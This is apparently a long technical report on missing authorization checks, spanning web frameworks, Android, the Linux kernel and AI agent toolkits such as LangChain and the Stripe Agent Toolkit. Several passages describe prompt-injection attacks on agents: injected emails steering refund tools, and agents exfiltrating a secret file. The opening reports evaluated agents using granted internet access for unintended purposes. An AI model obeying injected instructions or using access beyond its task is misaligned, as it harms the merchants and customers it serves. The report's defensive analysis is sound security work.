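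AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, but the agents used it for something else. None of them escaped the sandbox or tried to. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls.

AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and errors in the set-up made some of the tasks appear impossible by legitimate means. Because these conditions were unusual, the incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. It is still a clear example of the objection, because the sandbox worked as intended and the harmful traffic went out through a connection that AISI had left open on purpose.

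Supporters of sandboxing reply that the permissions were too wide. AISI drew much the same lesson. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, is now adding them to these exercises, and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. The merchant can go further and take the shell offline, because searching log files requires no network. If the shell also has no access to the payment key, an injected command has no way to contact the payment company.

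Narrow, short-lived credentials, like the customer tokens in the rebuilt support desk, help in the same way. Bhushan recommends having a trusted intermediary attach them to a request after a policy check. Claude Code has a similar feature, though it doesn't check each request's purpose. It can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy substitutes the key when the request goes to an approved host. Because the key is never in the sandbox, it can't be stolen from there, but an injected command can still use it by sending a harmful request to an approved host.

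Adam and colleagues noted that egress rules by domain are too coarse for some sites. A coding agent often needs GitHub, where developers share code, and Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as `github.com` can let data leak. A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow downloads from GitHub and refuse uploads. Refusing uploads would have stopped an agent from proposing malicious code to a stranger's project, but it would also stop an agent from submitting code its user asked for.

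## How often web applications omit security checks

The case against opt-in checks depends on how often developers forget them. Web applications have the longest record of this, because most web frameworks leave it to developers to write an authorization check for each page or action that needs one. Several research groups have built tools that search an application's code for missing checks.

### Searching for checks that have no standard form

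To find a missing check, a tool must be able to recognize checks. In *RoleCast*, Son, McKinley and Shmatikov (2011) point out that this is easy in Java's own library, where every check is a call to the security manager. Web applications have no such convention. One blog program in their study exits unless a certain constant is defined, another calls a function named `isAdmin`, and the bidding program DNscript looks for a member's name in the visitor's session.

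RoleCast therefore infers the checks from the code:

1. It finds every operation that adds, changes or deletes database records, and the paths through the code that lead there.
2. It looks for variables that determine whether the program reaches the operation. It keeps those where one outcome ends the program quickly, because a failed security check usually does.
3. It groups the paths by type of user, since an administrator's page needs a different check from a member's page.
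4. If at least half the paths in a group test the same variable, it treats that test as the group's security check and reports the paths that lack it. It also reports any operation that has no check at all.

Son and colleagues ran RoleCast on 11 open-source applications, nine in PHP and two in a Java-based language. It found 13 places in five of the applications where an attacker could change the database without authorization, and it raised three false alarms. Without the grouping in step 3, RoleCast would have raised 34 false alarms.

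PHP makes such gaps easy to create because a visitor can run any file in the application by putting its name in a web address. One DNscript file deletes closed bids and contains no check. A visitor who requests that file directly bypasses the pages that require a login.

Sun, Xu and Su's *Static Detection of Access Control Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, also published in 2011, describes a tool that infers the developer's intentions from links instead. The tool finds the pages that administrators and ordinary users can each reach by following links. If only administrators can reach a page this way, the tool treats it as meant for administrators. It then compares the output the server would produce for an administrator with the output for an ordinary user who requested the page directly. If the two are the same, the page probably has no check.

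Sun and colleagues tested seven PHP applications and found eight unguarded pages in five of them. Four of the eight were previously unknown. Their tool also raised two false alarms, one of them over a page that lets anyone reset the administrator's password but sends the new password only to the administrator's own email address.

The eight gaps had different causes. In the polling program PHPoll, all three administrator pages lacked a check, and one of them let any user change the administrator's login. In AWCM, a content management system, 46 of 47 administrator pages had the check. Its developer had put the check in a shared file, `control/common.php`, but each page had to load that file itself. The remaining page loaded a different file called `common.php`, so it ran without the check and displayed the entire database.

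### Missing checks in Ruby on Rails applications

In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications* (2016), Near and Jackson examined Ruby on Rails applications. The Rails framework offers something closer to a hook. A developer can register a filter, a function that runs before an action, and list the actions it applies to.

In MediumClone, a blogging program, the developer wrote a filter to confirm that visitors were working on their own profiles. The developer applied it to the actions that display the profile and show the editing form, but not to the action that saves changes. Anyone using the site normally would be checked at the form, but an attacker could send changes directly to the save action and overwrite anyone's profile. The Claude hook that covers the Write and Edit tools but not the shell has the same weakness, because it checks only the tools its author listed.

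Near and Jackson's tool, Space, finds every way an application can reveal or change stored data, and the conditions for each. It compares these "exposures" with a catalogue of seven common patterns, such as "users may edit what they own" and "anyone may read public objects", and reports any that match none. A person has to specify which of the application's data types correspond to users, owned objects and so on. This took 15 to 25 minutes per application.

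Of the 50 most-watched Rails applications on GitHub, 30 had access control. Space checked those 30, found 23 bugs in eight of them, and raised 10 false alarms. The false alarms all came from applications that treat one field of a record differently from the rest, such as a photo manager that lets users comment on a photo they don't own.

Developers most often forgot the simplest check, whether the visitor had logged in, which accounted for 10 of the 23 bugs. Five more involved ownership, three involved explicit permissions, three involved user profiles, and in two the application had made something public that should have been private.

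Almost none of the bugs were reachable through the application's normal pages, so an attacker would have to build the request by hand. Near and Jackson argue that ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because programmers write tests with normal uses in mind. Saltzer and Schroeder made much the same observation about ordinary users in 1975.

MediumClone also shows why these counts are probably too low. Its code never enforced the rule that users may change only their own posts. A tool that compares one part of a program with another can't detect a rule the developer forgot everywhere. Space caught the omission because its catalogue contains an ownership rule, but it would miss violations of unusual rules that aren't in the catalogue, and it doesn't follow data that leaves by a direct network connection. Son and colleagues could not measure how many missing checks RoleCast failed to detect.

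### The share of applications and the share of operations

These studies support very different statements about the share of applications with at least one missing check and the share of sensitive operations that lack one. The totals below are sums of each study's figures for individual applications.

| Study | Applications with a gap | Operations with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 5 of 11 (45%) | 13 of 798 database changes (1.6%) |
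| Sun and colleagues | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 78 administrator pages (10%) |
| Near and Jackson | 8 of 30 (27%) | 23 of 1,151 exposures (2.0%) |

The percentages in the last column are approximate and not strictly comparable. For example, Near and Jackson removed duplicate reports, so one bug may account for several exposures. But in every study, developers guarded most operations, and a substantial share of applications still had a gap.

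Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If each of *n* operations lacks its check with probability *p*, and the omissions are independent, the chance that an application has at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this comes to 63%. With 300 operations, it is 95%. So a team that remembers the check 99 times out of 100 will usually release a large enough application with at least one check missing.

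Real omissions aren't independent, though, so the share of operations that lack a check doesn't determine the share of applications with a gap. Suppose 1,000 applications have 100 operations each, and 1% of all the operations lack a check, which makes 1,000 gaps. If every application has exactly one gap, 100% of applications are affected. If ten applications lack every check and the rest lack none, 1% are affected.

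The Rails applications fall between these extremes. If each exposure independently had a 2% chance of a bug, about 14 of the 30 applications would have had at least one, but only eight did. Gaps cluster because the same person writes many of an application's checks, or because one filter with an incomplete list leaves several actions exposed.

The gaps are even more clearly clustered in Son and colleagues' results. The five applications with gaps contained only 90 of the 798 database changes, and the smallest of them, JSPblog, had no check on any of its three. The other six applications had 708 changes between them and no gap of this kind. Most of the applications were therefore much better than the 1.6% average, and a few were much worse.

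The result also depends on what counts as a gap. Son and colleagues separately listed four unchecked updates that they considered relatively harmless, such as changes to a counter. Including these raises the share of operations only slightly, from 1.6% to 2.1%, but raises the number of affected applications from five to eight out of 11.

An attacker needs only one useful gap, so the share of applications is the better guide to how many merchants are exposed. The share of operations is better for estimating how likely a developer is to forget the check on the next tool. The 2% assumed in the earlier example of thirty tools looks reasonable as such an estimate, at least for developers already trying to write checks.

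### Current prevalence figures

The studies above are old and small. The largest current dataset belongs to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications and ranks broken access control first. According to OWASP, an average of 3.73% of applications tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in that category.

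The 3.73% figure appears to be an average over the 40 weaknesses, not the share of applications with an access control flaw. A blog summary of the list, also titled *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), gives an average incidence of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15%. If a fifth of the applications tested for one weakness had it, the share with at least one of the 40 is unlikely to be as low as 3.73%. If all 40 occurred independently at the average rate, about 78% of applications would have at least one.

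OWASP has also published a much higher figure, that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control (quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized*). This may be a wording mistake. The corresponding sentence in the 2021 edition said that testers had *checked* 94% of applications for some form of broken access control, and in the 2025 data, 100% is the highest share of applications checked for any weakness in the category. It is also hard to believe that all 2.8 million applications had broken access control, since many presumably have nothing to protect.

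Neither number measures how often developers forget a check. OWASP's category also includes other weaknesses, such as those that let an attacker trick a server into sending requests. OWASP deliberately counts an application the same whether it has one instance of a weakness or 4,000, so its data can't show what share of operations lack a check. The data is also largely limited to what automated tools can test for, and a scanner without ownership records can't easily detect that the wrong customer has opened invoice 1043.

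MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the other widely cited ranking, is based on reported vulnerabilities. It puts missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. Incorrect authorization, where a check exists but makes the wrong decision, is 17th. "Authorization bypass through user-controlled key" rose from 30th to 24th. It occurs when an application doesn't check who owns a record, so a customer can change the invoice number in a request and receive somebody else's invoice.

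MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a dataset of 39,080 public vulnerability records from June 2024 to June 2025. The Top 25 list doesn't show what share of applications has a flaw, because the records don't include applications without one. A custom-built web application, such as the merchant's own support desk, rarely appears in public records.

Missing authorization's rise from ninth to fourth is also hard to interpret. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that MITRE changed how it assigns records to weaknesses in 2025, and that organizations that report many vulnerabilities may classify them differently from others. It is safer to conclude that the problem has persisted, since missing authorization was already sixth on a similar list in 2011, according to *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023).

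However, MITRE's list also gives the number of vulnerabilities of each type in a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Missing authorization has none, while "missing authentication for critical function", where the software doesn't check who the caller is, has 11. This may be because attackers find missing authorization less useful, perhaps because they often need an account to exploit it. Such attacks may also be harder to notice, since a request for another customer's invoice looks like any other request in a log.

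### Web applications written by AI

Language models write a growing share of web code, and in principle they could write the same check as reliably on the thirtieth page as on the first. An early test was a scan of 1,645 applications built with Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-English descriptions. In May 2025 the software engineer Matt Palmer reported that 170 of them, about 10%, had missing or inadequate access rules that let outsiders reach data such as users' names and email addresses.

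The cause was an opt-in check. In these applications, the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page's code. The key is harmless if the database has rules that limit each user to certain rows. Without those rules, the application still works correctly for its owner, but anyone else can send the same query and get the same results.

Palmer's 10% can't be compared with the 27% for Rails to show that AI writes safer code, because it is a share of applications and an outside scan can find only some kinds of gap. It is also weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than those of early 2025. But part of the problem doesn't depend on the model's skill. Someone who asks for "a page where customers can see their orders" hasn't mentioned that customers mustn't see each other's orders, and a tester who uses only one account won't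 notice if they can.

### Protections that are on by default

If forgetting is the problem, a framework that applies a protection automatically should do better than one that offers a function to call. Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), could test this by comparing nine implementations of the same web application. They searched each for vulnerabilities by reading the source code and running an automated attack tool.

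The study compared nine programs built to one specification and found no relationship between the programming language and the number of vulnerabilities. Protections that a framework applied automatically appeared effective, while those that developers had to apply by hand provided little value. Nine programs are too few to measure the difference reliably, and the teams differed in more than their frameworks. Still, using one specification avoids a major weakness of most such studies, which compare applications that do different things.

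The automatic protections included one against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser submit a form to another site where the visitor is logged in. Sites defend against this by putting an unpredictable token in each of their own forms and refusing submissions without it. Rails and Django, a Python framework, do this by default in new projects, and developers have to write an exemption to accept a form without the token.

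Output escaping also changed from an optional call to a default. If a customer enters program code as a name, a page that prints the name unaltered may run the code in another visitor's browser. In early versions of Rails, developers had to call a function on every value to make it safe to print. Since version 3, Rails has escaped every value unless the developer marks it as safe, and a reviewer can search for those marks.

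Cross-site scripting is still first on MITRE's list, and cross-site request forgery is third. But a count of vulnerability records doesn't show how many came from code with automatic protection switched on, so it is poor evidence against turning protection on by default.

Authorization is harder for a framework to automate than escaping output or checking tokens, because it depends on the application's data, such as who owns invoice 1043.

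A general default can do little more than require a login. Since version 5.1, released in 2024, Django has included middleware that requires a login for every page except those the developer marks as public. This protects a new page even if its author never thinks about it, but the developer has to enable the middleware by adding one line to the project's settings.

Near and Jackson's results suggest that requiring a login by default would address up to 10 of the 23 bugs they found, those where the application didn't require one. It would only partly fix some of these. For example, MediumClone let visitors change any post without logging in, and with a login requirement, any registered user could still change anyone's posts. The other 13 bugs involve ownership, permissions or what is meant to be public, so a login requirement wouldn't fix them.

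OWASP's data also offers some support for central mechanisms. OWASP suggests that greater use of standard authentication frameworks has reduced authentication failures, though it reports this as an impression rather than the result of a comparison.

Central interception can also fail. In March 2025 the maintainers of Next.js, a popular web framework, disclosed a flaw that let attackers skip the framework's middleware, where many developers had put their login checks. If an application had no other check, an attacker could reach pages meant for logged-in users. Applications that checked again where they read the data were still protected.

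Because the Next.js flaw was in a central mechanism, it exposed many applications at once, but a single update fixed it without any change to their own checks. Forgotten checks each expose one application and have to be found separately. This is a reason for the merchant to keep the check in the refund service even after adding one at the dispatcher.

### From web pages to agent tools

None of the samples represents web applications in general. Sun and colleagues chose programs that already had reported vulnerabilities, which is probably one reason their rates are the highest. Near and Jackson chose by popularity, but they acknowledge that many of their applications were abandoned or "toy" projects, and suspect that serious Rails applications are less often open source. Researchers presenting a new bug-finding tool also have little reason to publish a study in which it finds nothing. These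 biases raise the figures, but the tools also miss some gaps, which lowers them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A more important limit for agents is that the Rails figures cover only applications with some access control, because Near and Jackson excluded the 20 that had none. Some of those had nothing to protect, but any that should have had checks are missing from the 2%. The figure therefore measures how often developers miss a check once they have decided to write checks. Agent developers may not have made that decision, especially if they think of the model as part of their own program and not as an untrusted requester, and then every tool in the application is unchecked.

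Agents also lack a weak protection that web applications have. Most of the missing web checks affected requests that the normal pages never produce, so an attacker had to guess that an address existed. If the merchant's developer adds a check to the refund tool but forgets the voucher tool, an attacker who emails injected instructions doesn't need to guess the voucher tool's name, because it is already on the model's list of tools.

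Other differences favour agents. Developers have far fewer places to forget a check in an agent with a dozen tools than in a web application with 100 sensitive operations, provided that none of the tools is a shell. If each of twelve tools independently has a 2% chance of missing a check, the chance of at least one gap is 22%. Many tools also call a service that can itself check the customer's credential.

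Forgotten security checks are also hard to measure in web applications, because researchers must first guess what each developer treated as a check. Android and the Linux kernel have standard functions for security checks, so researchers can look for missing calls more directly.

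## How often mobile apps and operating systems omit security checks

An Android app needs a permission to send a text message or turn off the Wi-Fi, and the operating system checks for that permission on every request. But apps can offer functions to one another, and if the phone's Settings app turns off the Wi-Fi because a game asked it to, Android checks the permissions of Settings, not those of the game. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and the only protection is a check on the caller, which the developer of Settings has to remember to add.

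### Android apps that act for callers without permission

Felt, Wang and colleagues, in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), examined 872 apps, of which 16 came with Android 2.2 and the rest were popular downloads. They found that 320 (37%) held significant permissions and had a background component that any other app could call. These apps were not necessarily vulnerable, since the component might do nothing sensitive. They also built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five of the 16 built-in apps. In one of the five, Settings, on-screen buttons sent a message to a background component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off, and the component accepted the same message from any app.

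A developer can prevent this with a line in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components, or with a run-time check. Felt and colleagues excluded components protected in the manifest, then examined 50 random apps with public components. Only one used a run-time check to protect such a component, though some of the other 49 probably had nothing to protect.

Felt and colleagues concluded that a defence cannot rely on developers to "opt in", because most aren't security experts and the harm doesn't affect their own app. They proposed that the operating system reduce an app's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app. This blocked all the attacks they had found, though some apps might have to request more permissions to keep working. A similar rule would limit the merchant's agent to the customer's authority once the agent opened the customer's email.

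Recent studies still find such gaps. In *Beyond Sensitive APIs*, Deng, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,750 apps that ten leading phone makers preinstall. They looked at content providers, the components through which apps share data, and reported 819 vulnerable paths in 424 of them. In a random sample of 492 paths, they confirmed 468 with working attacks.

Some of the 819 paths have checks that are too weak. One messaging app, installed on hundreds of millions of devices, required a permission to read the user's texts but none to change them. It reserved some changes for a trusted synchronization program, but it identified that program by a parameter in the caller's request. Any app could therefore claim to be that program and rewrite the user's messages.

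In *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries*, Christan (2026) tested Google's own apps and other standard components on Android 17. In 54 of 120 evaluations, tests on a phone confirmed that a request from an app with no special permissions got past an expected check. Christan chose places where gaps seemed likely, so the study gives no failure rate. Protection held in 8 of the 29 content providers and 4 of the 14 background services, but in none of the 27 screens or 11 broadcast receivers. Christan suggests that protection held more often where Android supplies ready-made ways to check each request, but a hand-picked sample can't establish this. Developers also still have to switch on some of those protections.

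### Servers that trust the app

Many apps keep their users' data on a server, which can't rely on the app to have checked anything because an attacker can send requests without the app. Zuo, Zhao and Lin, in *AuthScope* (2017), tested servers for missing ownership checks without seeing their code. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It logs in to an app as two test users, Alice and Bob, and records the requests that each sends.
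2. It finds the values that differ between the two users and keeps those an attacker could guess or look up, such as a short account number or an email address.
3. It sends Alice's request again with one of Bob's values in it. If the reply contains Bob's data, it flags that server interface.
4. It runs the app without logging in and discards any flagged interface that serves the same data to everyone.

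In one app for pet owners, Alice was user 21690 and Bob was 21691. Each request carried a long random token as proof of login, but the server didn't check that the token and the user number belonged to the same person, even though it had the information to do so. When a request combined Alice's token with Bob's number, the server returned Bob's notifications.

AuthScope found 597 vulnerable interfaces behind 306 (6.3%) of 4,838 popular apps that offered Facebook login. This is probably an undercount, because the tool explored only part of each app and tried only guessable values.

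The fourth step removed 2,379 of the 2,976 flagged interfaces, so about 80% of those that seemed to lack a check were supposed to be public. This supports the view that a framework can't infer an authorization policy from traffic alone, since the same exchange can be a leak in one application and normal service in another.

### Certificate validation after Android changed its defaults

Certificate validation is a different problem, because Android does it correctly by default. When an app opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate, a signed document that links the server's name to its encryption key. Without this check, whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can pose as the user's bank. Developers could replace Android's check with their own code, and some wrote code that accepted any certificate.

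In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl and colleagues analyzed 13,500 popular free apps and found that 8% contained code that left them open to man-in-the-middle attacks. They then attacked 100 apps and succeeded against 41.

Google responded with safer defaults. Android 7, released in 2016, let developers customize certificate checks in a configuration file instead of writing code. Android 9, released in 2018, blocked unencrypted connections unless the developer allowed them. These changes applied only to apps that targeted the newer versions, but by November 2019 Google Play required every new app and update to target Android 9 or later.

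*Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) found that 99,212 of 1,335,322 free Android apps had a custom configuration file, and that 88.87% of those files made the app less secure than the default. Apps with these less secure files were only 6.6% of the total. The 88.87% figure is weak evidence about the default itself, because developers who were content with the default had no reason to write a file.

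The figures for unencrypted connections are more useful. Of the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, 84,060 allowed such connections in the configuration file, and 174,369 allowed them with a one-line setting in the manifest. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 42% and 46% of the apps overrode the default block for at least some connections. More than half kept the default, which required no action from their developers.

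Many of the exemptions served little purpose. Oltrogge and colleagues found 8,935 apps that allowed unencrypted connections to servers that supported encryption. Another 1,609 apps contained a snippet, copied from an advertising library's instructions, that permitted unencrypted traffic everywhere except to the placeholder address `example.com`. The researchers also monitored the traffic of 20 random apps that had an exemption, and 13 sent user data unencrypted.

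Google also left the old method in place, so custom code could still override a safe configuration. Google had promised that Google Play would reject apps with unsafe validation code, but the store accepted 16 of the 18 flawed test versions that Oltrogge and colleagues submitted, including one whose certificate check did nothing. A scan of 15,000 current apps found vulnerable code in 5,511 (36.7%). This doesn't show that apps had become worse since 2012, because the scan used a different tool and didn't test whether the code ever ran.

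If an agent framework denies unlisted tools by default, many developers will probably write exemptions, some copied from a tool supplier's instructions. The framework can at least require them to put every exemption in one configuration file. Oltrogge and colleagues could count exemptions in over a million apps because a program can read a settings file reliably, whereas flaws in custom code were much harder to assess. Framework builders would find it harder than mobile platform owners to move existing applications to the new default, since they usually don't control an app store that can refuse old versions.

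### Guarded and unguarded paths inside Android

Android's own engineers also leave out checks. Android provides functions such as Wi-Fi and telephony through system services, which usually check an app's permission as soon as a request arrives. If two kinds of request lead to the same internal function, both need the check.

*Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that traces the calls each service method can make, finds pairs of methods that reach the same internal function, and reports any pair with different security checks. For example, the Telecom service required a system-only permission to end a phone call, but the Telephony service also ended calls when it received a certain broadcast message from any sender, so an app with no permissions could end the user's calls.

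Shao and colleagues ran Kratos on four standard versions of Android and two versions customized for particular phones. After they removed false alarms by hand, the number of inconsistencies per version ranged from 16 in the standard Android 4.4 to 102 in a Samsung phone's software. Most were harmless in practice, often because both paths required a permission that ordinary apps can't get. Shao and colleagues found 14 distinct vulnerabilities that an ordinary app could exploit. Android's security team had responded on 11 and confirmed them all, but rated them low in severity.

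The standard versions had one exploitable inconsistency for every 126 to 186 service methods, or less than 1%, compared with about 2% of exposures in the Rails applications. But Kratos, like the web tools that compare one part of a program with another, can't find a resource that is unguarded everywhere. Neither can *AceDroid* (2018), a later tool that also compares paths.

Sometimes the engineers didn't know whether a check was needed. In the source code of Android 5.0.1, Shao and colleagues found a method that reports whether the user has set a password, with the comment "Do we need a permissions check here?" above its only instruction. In another method, an engineer had written in a comment that only the device administrator's software may call it, but had left out the check to enforce this.

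Eleven of the 14 vulnerabilities involved interfaces that Android hides from app developers. Apps could still call these interfaces, so hiding them mainly kept reviewers from seeing them. The merchant would make the same mistake by removing a tool from the list shown to the model but leaving it in the dispatcher's table.

### Linux Security Modules

Linux has a framework designed for complete mediation, called Linux Security Modules (LSM). By the early 2000s, several projects had built stronger access control for Linux. The kernel's developers didn't want to choose among them, so they asked for a common framework that could load any of them. According to *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which borrows the design to monitor language models, LSM places hooks in the kernel just before an access to an internal object, such as a file or a process. At each hook, the kernel passes the details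 of the operation to the loaded module, which allows or refuses it.

An LSM hook sits close to the object it protects, so two system calls that use the same internal function can share one check, whereas Android's services check at the entrance and need a check at every one. But kernel developers add each LSM hook by hand as an ordinary function call, and the kernel still compiles and runs if one is missing. In 2006, developers found that `readv` and `writev`, variants of the read and write calls, lacked the hook that checks permission to use a file. A program could use them to get around restrictions on ordinary reads and writes.

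*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) had already shown how to search for such gaps. CQUAL is a tool that adds qualifiers to the types in a C program. A type records what kind of value something is, such as a file, and a qualifier records one more fact about it. The paper uses two qualifiers, "unchecked" and "checked". Every protected object starts as unchecked and becomes checked when it passes through an authorization hook. Functions that perform sensitive operations accept only checked objects, so any path that skips the hook produces a type error.

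The method exposed an exploitable flaw in the code that locks files. In simplified form, the kernel did this:

```
file = look_up(number)     unchecked
hook(file)                 checked
lock(number)               looks the file up again: unchecked
```

A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel checked the right file but then passed the number to the locking function, which looked up the file again. Between the check and the second lookup, another thread of the program could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would then lock a file that no hook had checked. A person reading the code would see a hook in the proper place, but the type error showed that the check and the operation could apply to different files.

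The analysis showed that some hook had checked each object, but not that it was the right hook for the operation. People also had to specify which kinds of object required protection. *AutoISES* (Tan and colleagues, 2008) reduced that work by inferring the rules from the code. If the kernel usually calls a certain check before it touches a certain kind of data, the tool treats this as a rule and reports the paths that break it. It inferred 84 rules for Linux and Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, and found eight vulnerabilities, seven of which developers confirmed. The approach relies on most of the code being correct, so it would miss a check that developers usually forget. Shao and colleagues point out that it also needs a complete list of the functions that count as checks, which was available for the Linux kernel but not for Android.

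In 2019, other researchers applied *PeX* to version 4.18.5 of the kernel. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes PeX as matching permission checks to the sensitive functions they protect, in order to find missing checks. This is difficult in Linux because the kernel often looks up which function to call in a table at run time, so a tool has to work out every function that such a call could reach. PeX reported 36 new errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. The 36 involve older kinds of permission check as well as LSM hooks, and they include redundant checks, which waste time but leave nothing exposed. Linux therefore still had errors in its permission checks 17 years after the first of these tools, even though its code is very closely reviewed.

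The kernel has hundreds of permission checks, so errors on this scale suggest that its developers seldom forget one. But each new version can add a path that lacks a check, so someone has to run the analysis again for every release.

### Which of these conditions agent frameworks meet

The Linux tools work because the kernel is unusually well suited to them. It protects a few kinds of objects, such as files, processes and network connections, and its checks have known names. Its source code is available in one place, and an ordinary program can open a file only through the kernel.

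An agent framework can meet some of these conditions at its dispatcher, which is far smaller than a kernel. If every tool call goes through one function and the framework defines one standard hook, an analysis tool can verify that no path through the dispatcher's code runs an agent tool without calling the hook. If developers instead write their own checks inside each agent tool, the checks have no standard form, and the analysis tool has to infer which code is a check, as RoleCast did for web applications.

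The protected objects are the larger problem. The framework lists tools, but the merchant wants to protect money and customer records, and the tools' names don't show which tools can affect them. A proof about the dispatcher would therefore cover every declared tool call but not every refund, because the order server and the shell can still issue refunds themselves.

The merchant can still use the idea behind CQUAL in code it controls. Suppose the refund function accepts only an `ApprovedRefund`, a type of value that only the policy check can create. Nobody can alter the value afterwards, so the refund goes to the account that the policy approved. If a colleague writes a new tool that calls the refund function with a plain amount and account number, the program won't compile, so the colleague doesn't have to remember the check. Languages such as Python don't enforce types before a program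 runs, so there the merchant would have to run a separate type checker on every change. As with the separate refund service, this works only if no other code holds the payment key.

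## What agent frameworks and tool servers check by default

By default, LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, CrewAI and AutoGen run tool calls without checking authorization. An application built on one of them has complete mediation only if its developer adds the check or the service behind each tool performs it. Tool servers vary more because each has its own developer, but many also have missing or weak checks.

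### From validation to execution in three toolkits

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, a library that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether, after the model emits a tool call, fixed code checks that the actual argument values are authorized before anything happens, and refuses the call if that check fails. The findings apply to version 0.14.23 of LlamaIndex and to specific saved versions of the other code.

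LangChain has two routes from the model to a tool, an older dispatcher and LangGraph's `ToolNode`. Both look up the tool's name in a table and hand over to the same shared code, which in simplified form does this:

```
tool = table[call.name]         does the tool exist?
args = validate(call.args)      do the arguments have the right form?
tool.run(args)                  the refund goes out
```

No policy check runs between the second and third lines. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop it.

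LlamaIndex confirms that the requested tool exists and then calls it with the model's arguments. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an error message as an ordinary result and doesn't record a security event. A person reviews a call only if the tool's author wrote that step into the tool.

The Stripe toolkit carries the most risk because its tools move money. It offers a list of permitted actions, and the merchant can also restrict the Stripe key's permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies, so a key that can issue a $45 refund can also issue one for $4,500. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote tool server, which may make further checks.

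All three therefore provide capability gating without per-call authorization. Reading the source code gives stronger evidence of this than testing, because a test covers only the calls someone thought to send. The unauthorized payout change that Mellafe Zuvic sent through LangChain's dispatcher also succeeded in LlamaIndex.

### LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol

*Delegation Without Trust* dealt more broadly with systems in which agents pass work to other agents. It covered four attacks: misusing an agent's existing authority, replaying a stolen credential, gaining permissions beyond the task, and taking over a sub-agent with broad access. It also set eight requirements, such as short-lived credentials and a complete audit trail.

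In a test of LangGraph 1.2.10, the framework ran out-of-scope tool calls. A script made the calls in place of a model, so the test did not measure whether a model would make them. Only the LangGraph result came from running the framework. The results for CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 came from inspecting the code that runs tools, and those for the Model Context Protocol came from reading its July 2026 authorization specification.

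By default, the three frameworks prevented none of the attacks and met none of the requirements. The protocol did somewhat better because its tokens are short-lived and each is valid for only one server, which limits how a stolen token can be used. But nothing in the specification narrows an agent's authority when it delegates to another agent.

Meeting "none of the eight requirements" is less serious than it sounds, because *Delegation Without Trust* comes from VotalAI, which sells a product built to meet those requirements, and most developers would not expect an agent library to handle some of them, such as automatic key rotation. The protocol's marks are also uncertain, since one comparison lists partial key rotation and revocation and another lists neither. The finding about LangGraph is better supported because it agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which used a different method.

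*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on applications built on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source agent with its own runtime. All the tests used gpt-4o-mini, an older model that attempted the unauthorized action in every one of its trials in Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model test. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after an attacker has fooled the model than of how often current models would be fooled.

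In one experiment, four agents had to summarize a deployment report. They also had tools to read, encode and write files. A malicious instruction told them to read a secret file, encode its contents and write them into a report. All four read the secret file. Capability gating couldn't prevent this, because they were allowed to use every tool involved.

Another experiment split the work between a decoder with no access to files and an executor that could create them. The decoder unscrambled a message that contained an instruction to create a file, and the application automatically passed the text to the executor. The executor created the file in all four systems, although LangChain's version got the name wrong. Denying file access to the decoder didn't prevent this, because the executor acted on the decoder's output.

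### Later releases and AutoGen's successor

*Delegation Without Trust* tested a LangGraph release about two months after Mellafe Zuvic's audit, and the LangGraph finding still held. LangChain's current hook for tool calls still runs only if a developer adds it. The findings for LlamaIndex, CrewAI and the Stripe toolkit apply to the audited versions, and later versions may differ.

AutoGen is unlikely to gain an authorization check. It will still get bug fixes and security patches but no investment in new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. In February, Microsoft (2026) described its Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft library.

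The successor also runs all tools without user approval unless the developer requires it, according to Microsoft's safety guidance. Microsoft tells developers to treat arguments from the model as untrusted, as they would treat a user's input to a website. It also refers them to FIDES, optional middleware that labels data and applies policies before sensitive tools run.

Vercel's AI SDK, a JavaScript library, has a similar default. According to AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, a tool that comes with code to execute runs automatically when the model calls it, unless the developer adds an approval setting.

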